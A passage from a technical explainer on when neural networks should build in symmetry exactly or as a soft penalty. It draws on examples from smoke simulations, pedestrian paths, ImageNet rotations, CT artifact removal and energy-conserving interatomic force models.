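The first term measures the fit, the second penalises the equivariance error, and the third is an ordinary penalty on large weights. Without the third term, any β above zero would give w1 = w2 = 1, exactly as a hard constraint does, because nothing else in the loss would depend on w2. The strength of a soft constraint therefore matters here only because another preference opposes it. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

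w1 = (β + 0.1)/(1.2β + 0.11) and w2 = β/(1.2β + 0.11).

The prediction at (1, 0) is w1, and the prediction at the unseen input (0, 1) is w2.

| Constraint | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) | Error at (0, 1) if the truth is 1 | Error at (0, 1) if the truth is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 0.91 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Soft, β = 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Soft, β = 10 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
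| Hard | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

If the symmetry is exact, the right answer at (0, 1) is 1, and the hard constraint is much better than β = 0.1. If the right answer is 0.6, β = 0.1 is better, and β = 0.24 would be almost exactly right. The hard constraint has a lower error than β = 0.1 whenever the right answer is above 0.63, halfway between their predictions.

Developers usually choose such a coefficient by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on validation data, which are examples held out from training. If the validation data resemble the training data, they also have x2 = 0, so the validation error depends only on w1. This error is lowest for β = 0, which is the worst of the four choices at (0, 1) under either version of the truth.

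A single labelled example at (0, 1) changes this. If its label is 0.6 and we add its squared error to the loss, the prediction there becomes 0.57 with the soft constraint (β = 0.1) and 0.73 with the hard one. If its label is 1, both models predict 0.91. With data on both sides of the swap, the soft constraint does as well as the hard one when the symmetry is exact and better when it is not. Without such data, we have to guess how nearly the symmetry holds in order to choose between them.

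The same difficulty arises with rotations. A vertical force, such as gravity, breaks the symmetry under tilting but not under rotation about the vertical axis. If the training examples differ only by rotations about that axis, even a network that is equivariant under all rotations can fit them. Wang therefore tested a free-path model, in which a penalised free path runs beside an equivariant one, using rotations of up to 90 degrees about random axes. The range of transformations in the training data also mattered in Wang's other experiments, where enlarging an unconstrained model gave neither a low prediction error nor exact equivariance when augmentation covered only part of the group.

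### Fluids, pendulums and pedestrians

Wang and colleagues, who developed relaxed weight sharing, prove that if the true function's largest equivariance error is E and the transformations preserve lengths, every exactly equivariant model is wrong by at least E/2 somewhere. In the earlier example of a steady wind, E was 4 metres, and the best equivariant model missed both landing points by 2 metres.

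Their experiments use simulated smoke rising through a closed box. To break shift symmetry, they made the smoke more buoyant in one half of the box. To break rotation symmetry, they varied the buoyancy with the position of the inlet. Each network received ten past frames and predicted the next 20. The table gives root-mean-square errors, averaged over three training runs. Some tests used later times in the training simulations, others used new simulations of the same kind, which are close to in-distribution, and neither set involved a transformation shift.

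| Symmetry and test | Unconstrained | Hard | Free path | Relaxed weight sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts, later times | 1.56 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Shifts, new simulations | 1.79 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Rotations, later times | 1.21 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Rotations, new simulations | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Relaxed weight sharing had the lowest error in every row, and a second version of it reached 0.67 on new simulations with rotations. The free-path networks beat the hard constraint at later times but lost to it on new simulations, so softening a constraint does not always improve generalisation. For shifts, the free path was a fully connected network with no preference for nearby pixels, which probably made it prone to overfitting. The unconstrained network for shifts was also fully connected, so its large errors do not come from the missing symmetry alone.

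These conditions suit a soft constraint well because the buoyancy differs between the halves of the box in the same way in training and testing, and the training data contain smoke in both halves. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied how strongly the smoke broke rotation symmetry across ten small data sets. The equivariance error of their relaxed network followed that of the data more closely than the other networks' errors did. The hard-constrained network's error stayed at zero.

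On measurements of real air jets, relaxing rotation symmetry reduced the error from 0.21 to 0.17 at later times and from 0.27 to 0.16 in new regions of the flow. Relaxing scaling symmetry reduced it only from 0.15 to 0.14 at later times and from 0.16 to 0.15 in new regions. On ocean currents, networks with no constraint, a hard constraint or a relaxed constraint were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the currents have rotation symmetry but building it in gives little advantage on this task.

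Finzi and colleagues, who proposed the free-path method, compared it with hard-constrained and unconstrained networks on a double pendulum and on a problem about the inertia of rigid bodies. They tested versions of each data set in which the symmetry was exact, approximate or wrong. When the symmetry was exact, the free-path network matched the hard-constrained one. When it was approximate, such as for a pendulum in the wind, the free-path network beat both of the others. When it was wrong, the free-path network matched the unconstrained one. The two-feature example follows the same pattern once the training data include both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Finzi and colleagues also report better control of simulated walking robots, where ground contact and a preferred direction of travel break the symmetry.

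Wilson, a co-author of that work, adds that when the symmetry was exact, the free-path network became almost perfectly equivariant after very little data. This result supports soft constraints where the network can learn the symmetry from the data, but it gives little information about inputs far from the data, where the free path can still produce an output.

In a less controlled example, Rahman and colleagues used layers with an adjustable cut-off to predict where people would walk in five outdoor scenes. They averaged the error over the original paths and paths rotated by up to 30 degrees. A strictly equivariant Transformer was less accurate than an ordinary one in four of the five scenes. The adjustable version was more accurate than both in all five, with an average position error 1% to 8% below the ordinary Transformer's. A plausible reason is that streets and entrances make some walking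 directions more common than others, so orientation helps predict where people will go.

### Photographs and image restoration

Rahman and colleagues also added their layers to pretrained image classifiers and fine-tuned the resulting models. The table gives a vision Transformer's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The canonicalised version first turns each photograph to a standard pose. Most ImageNet photographs are upright, so the upright test is in-distribution and the rotated tests are a transformation shift.

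| Accuracy (%) | Upright | Up to 15° | Up to 30° | Up to 45° | Up to 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.7 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 72.7 |
| Canonicalised | 76.5 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| Adjustable layers | 82.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 79.4 | 77.6 |

The adjustable layers are the most accurate in every column, but their lead over canonicalisation shrinks from 5.8 points on upright photographs to 1.6 points for rotations of up to 60 degrees. If their accuracy kept falling at the same rate, canonicalisation would overtake them at about 75 degrees. The soft constraint helps most with small transformations, while canonicalisation gives nearly constant accuracy, as we would expect from the equal-error theorem.

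The comparison also understates what a hard constraint can do. Rotating a photograph cuts off its corners, so the canonicalised network was not exactly invariant. Its lower accuracy on upright photographs may come from errors in finding the pose. Gains from the adjustable layers were smaller for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, at 0.1 points on upright photographs and 0.4 on those rotated by up to 30 degrees.

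The need for precise outputs in image restoration is another reason to avoid hard constraints. Bai, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Regularization-Guided Equivariant Approach for Image Restoration*, point out that equivariant networks often build their filters from a limited set of smooth functions so that a computer can rotate them, which reduces the detail the filters can represent. Bai and colleagues instead use ordinary filters and penalise the equivariance error in every layer.

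In one task, networks removed the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, and each extra decibel corresponds to a mean squared error about 21% lower. The training and test scans contained different patients' images and implants but came from the same procedure, so the test is in-distribution. Bai and colleagues tried each constraint on three existing networks:

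| Network | Ordinary | Best hard-constrained version | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDNet | 41.33 | 42.01 | 42.07 |
| DICDNet | 42.38 | 42.47 | 43.04 |
| OSCNet | 42.63 | 42.78 | 43.00 |

The penalty gave the best score each time, although the difference on ACDNet was tiny. The choice of hard-constrained design mattered more than the choice between hard and soft, since the four hard-constrained versions of ACDNet ranged from 40.15 to 42.01. Bai and colleagues also gave these versions a quarter of the original number of channels. For a group convolution with quarter turns, that keeps the number of multiplications the same but leaves a quarter of the weights. Part of the penalty's advantage may therefore come from the extra weights.

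The comparison was repeated on photographs with rain, where a streak looks much the same after a half turn. The penalised network again did better than the ordinary network and every hard-constrained version on all four data sets. On two of those sets, every hard-constrained version did worse than the ordinary network.

### Does a penalty scale as well as a hard constraint?

In their experiments on interatomic potentials, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested a soft constraint on the plain message-passing network. For each molecule, they added the average loss on five randomly rotated copies, with the forces rotated to match. This term compares predictions with labels, so it is closer to augmentation than to a direct penalty on the equivariance error.

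Training on six versions of each molecule takes six times the compute. The network's loss fell slightly faster as the number of different molecules grew, but more slowly as the number of weights grew. These changes cancelled, leaving the scaling exponent for compute at about 0.14. If reaching any given loss takes six times the compute, the loss at equal compute is about 29% higher (6^0.142 ≈ 1.29). These were in-distribution tests with tens of millions of molecules. The extra versions would be more useful with scarce data and plentiful compute.

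The result does not rule out every penalty. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested only one kind, at one strength. They also tried a penalty that measures the effect of very small rotations, but could not get training to be stable with it. Nobody has yet measured how a penalty on the hidden features, like the one that helped Elhag, Raja and colleagues' Transformer, changes the exponents.

### Energy conservation in force models

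Interatomic potentials must also satisfy a constraint that a network cannot learn from data augmentation. True forces are the negative gradient of an energy, so they do no net work on atoms that move around and return to their starting positions. If a network predicts an energy and differentiates it to get the forces, those forces have this property automatically. Differentiation makes each prediction two to three times slower, so several recent networks predict the forces directly and learn to conserve energy only approximately.

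The resulting errors can matter even when they are small. Suppose a particle of mass 1 moves at speed 1 in a circle of radius 1, pulled towards the centre by a force equal to its distance from the centre. Its total energy is 1, half kinetic and half potential. One network predicts a central force that is 1% too strong. That force is still the gradient of an energy, so a simulation stays stable. Another network predicts the central force correctly but adds a sideways push of 0.01 in the direction of motion. The force error is 0.01 in both cases, but the sideways push does 0.01 × 2π ≈ 0.063 units of work per lap, about 6% of the particle's energy. If the sideways push grows with distance like the central force, its force field is also exactly equivariant under rotation, so enforcing that symmetry would not prevent the error.

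Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, tested this on liquid water with PET, the potential without built-in rotation symmetry. They trained one version that differentiates an energy and another that predicts forces directly. The direct version's force error on test data was about 30% higher (24.8 against 19.4 meV/Å), but the two versions differed far more in simulation. When the direct version was used in a simulation that should keep total energy constant, the water heated up by about 7 degrees per trillionth of a second, which would be 7,000 degrees over a billionth of a second. With ORB, a general-purpose model that also predicts forces directly and was not trained on this water data, the water heated ten times as fast.

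With steps of a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), PET drifts by only 0.007 degrees per step, so a test of single predictions can easily miss the drift. But a molecular simulation can take a million steps. Gruver and colleagues' pendulum predictions were much shorter, which may explain why energy conservation hardly mattered for them.

A thermostat can remove the extra heat by adjusting the atoms' velocities. A weak thermostat left the water 13 degrees too warm. A strong one corrected the temperature but made the molecules diffuse about five times more slowly, which cancels the gain in speed for users who want to observe slow processes. A third kind, which adjusts all velocities together, brought the average temperature to within a degree of the target but left the oxygen atoms 10 degrees too warm and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold.

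Energy conservation is hard to impose as a soft constraint. It requires the matrix of the forces' derivatives to be symmetric, so moving atom A must change the force on atom B exactly as moving B changes the force on A. A structure with 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, which gives 4,005 pairs of entries to compare. Calculating the whole matrix at every training step would take far too much compute. Data augmentation doesn't help either, because no transformation of the input teaches the property.

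Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti recommend training the network on direct forces first, because this is fast, and then fine-tuning it to predict an energy whose gradient gives the forces. In their tests, the fine-tuned network was as accurate as one trained with the constraint from the start, and took much less time to train. A simulation can also use direct forces and correct them with energy-based forces every eighth step. This gave nearly the same results as using energy-based forces throughout, and took only about 20% longer than using direct forces alone.

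Bigi and colleagues later used the same two stages for the 730-million-weight PET. They report that direct-force models often perform worse in applications than models that conserve energy, even when their test errors are equal or lower. Better training data may reduce the problem, since a model that predicts energy-conserving forces accurately enough must nearly conserve energy too. But we can't tell from test error alone whether the remaining errors will accumulate.

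### What small asymmetries do to titanium

The search for a stable form of titanium shows both an advantage and a risk of learned symmetry. A search that uses an exactly equivariant model cannot leave the unstable body-centred cubic crystal, but one that uses PET can. PET predicts slightly different stresses along axes that should be equivalent, and the resulting distortion grows until the crystal settles close to a face-centred cubic structure. This structure is locally stable, but titanium's most stable structure at low temperature is hexagonal. When Bigi and colleagues started from the hexagonal crystal, PET distorted it only slightly and its predicted vibrations hardly changed.

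Averaging PET's predictions over rotations and reflections delayed the departure from the unstable crystal but did not prevent it. The average covered a finite number of orientations, so a small asymmetry remained. Near an unstable balance, a small disturbance grows in proportion to its size. If it doubled at each step, making the initial disturbance 1,000 times smaller would delay the outcome by only about ten steps.

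Whether the asymmetry helps depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a stable structure wants the crystal to leave the unstable one, and with an equivariant model they can distort it slightly at the start to make this happen. Someone studying titanium at high temperature, where the body-centred cubic form is stable, needs to preserve its symmetry, and with PET they can do so by removing the parts of the predicted forces and stresses that would break it. Both kinds of model can therefore do both jobs, but an automated search may give a misleading result if nobody has checked which behaviour it needs.

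### Relaxing the constraint in training, or averaging afterwards

A network can have a soft constraint during training and a hard one in use. One method described earlier adds free layers to an equivariant network during training and removes them by the end. The extra weights give gradient descent more directions to reduce the loss, which may help it avoid poor solutions. The final network is exactly equivariant, so the equal-error theorem applies to it in full. But if the true function breaks the symmetry, this network has the same error floor as any other equivariant network.

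Imposing the constraint abruptly can undo much of what the network has learned. In the two-feature example, training with β = 0.1 gives the weights (0.87, 0.43). Replacing both with their average gives (0.65, 0.65), and the prediction at the training input (1, 0) falls from 0.87 to 0.65. Training further while keeping the weights equal raises the prediction to 0.83. For the same reason, the direct-force networks need fine-tuning after the switch to an energy.

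Test-time averaging leaves training unchanged and averages the trained network's outputs over transformed inputs. For the unconstrained two-feature model, whose weights are (0.91, 0), averaging gives a prediction of 0.45 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the right answer is 1 at both points, averaging reduces the mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.30, but makes the prediction on the training input much worse. A model constrained to have equal weights during training has a mean squared error of 0.03.

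Averaging is more useful when the application needs symmetry for its own sake. In Bigi and colleagues' test of relaxing crystals under a strict tolerance, the direct-force version of PET preserved the original symmetry in only 16% of crystals, compared with 70% for the version that differentiates an energy. Averaging raised the direct-force version to 77%. Most of the distortions were small, since the direct-force version reached 81% without averaging when the tolerance was ten times looser.

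Averaging forces over rotations does not make them conserve energy. In the example of the circling particle, the sideways push is already equivariant under rotation, so averaging it over all rotations leaves it unchanged.

### Conditions that favour each choice

A hard constraint is better when the designer has strong reasons to believe the symmetry is exact and the model will be used on inputs transformed in ways that are rare or missing in its training data. In those cases, the designer cannot use validation data to choose how strong a soft constraint's penalty should be. A hard constraint is also better when predictions feed into one another over many steps, unless the user has an easy way to correct the accumulated error. These advantages must justify any extra computation.

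A soft constraint is better when the symmetry is approximate and the training data show where it fails. The violation must also be the same in use as in training, like the uneven buoyancy in the smoke simulations. If the wind in the training data always blows east, a soft model can learn that a thrown object drifts east, but its predictions will be wrong when the wind blows north. If the designer can measure the cause of the violation, in this case the wind, it is safer to give it to an equivariant model as an input, provided the training data include enough different winds relative to the throw.

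Soft constraints also suit large pretrained networks that would be expensive to rebuild, especially if the expected transformations are small. To choose the strength of the constraint, developers should hold out whole ranges of orientations, positions or scales for validation, instead of a random sample of the training data. If the data contain only one orientation, developers can't run this test and have to rely on their knowledge of the problem.

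When a constraint is exact but slows down every training step, as with energy conservation, training without it and then fine-tuning with it can save much of the extra time. If the final model has to satisfy the constraint exactly, fine-tuning should use a model that satisfies it by construction.
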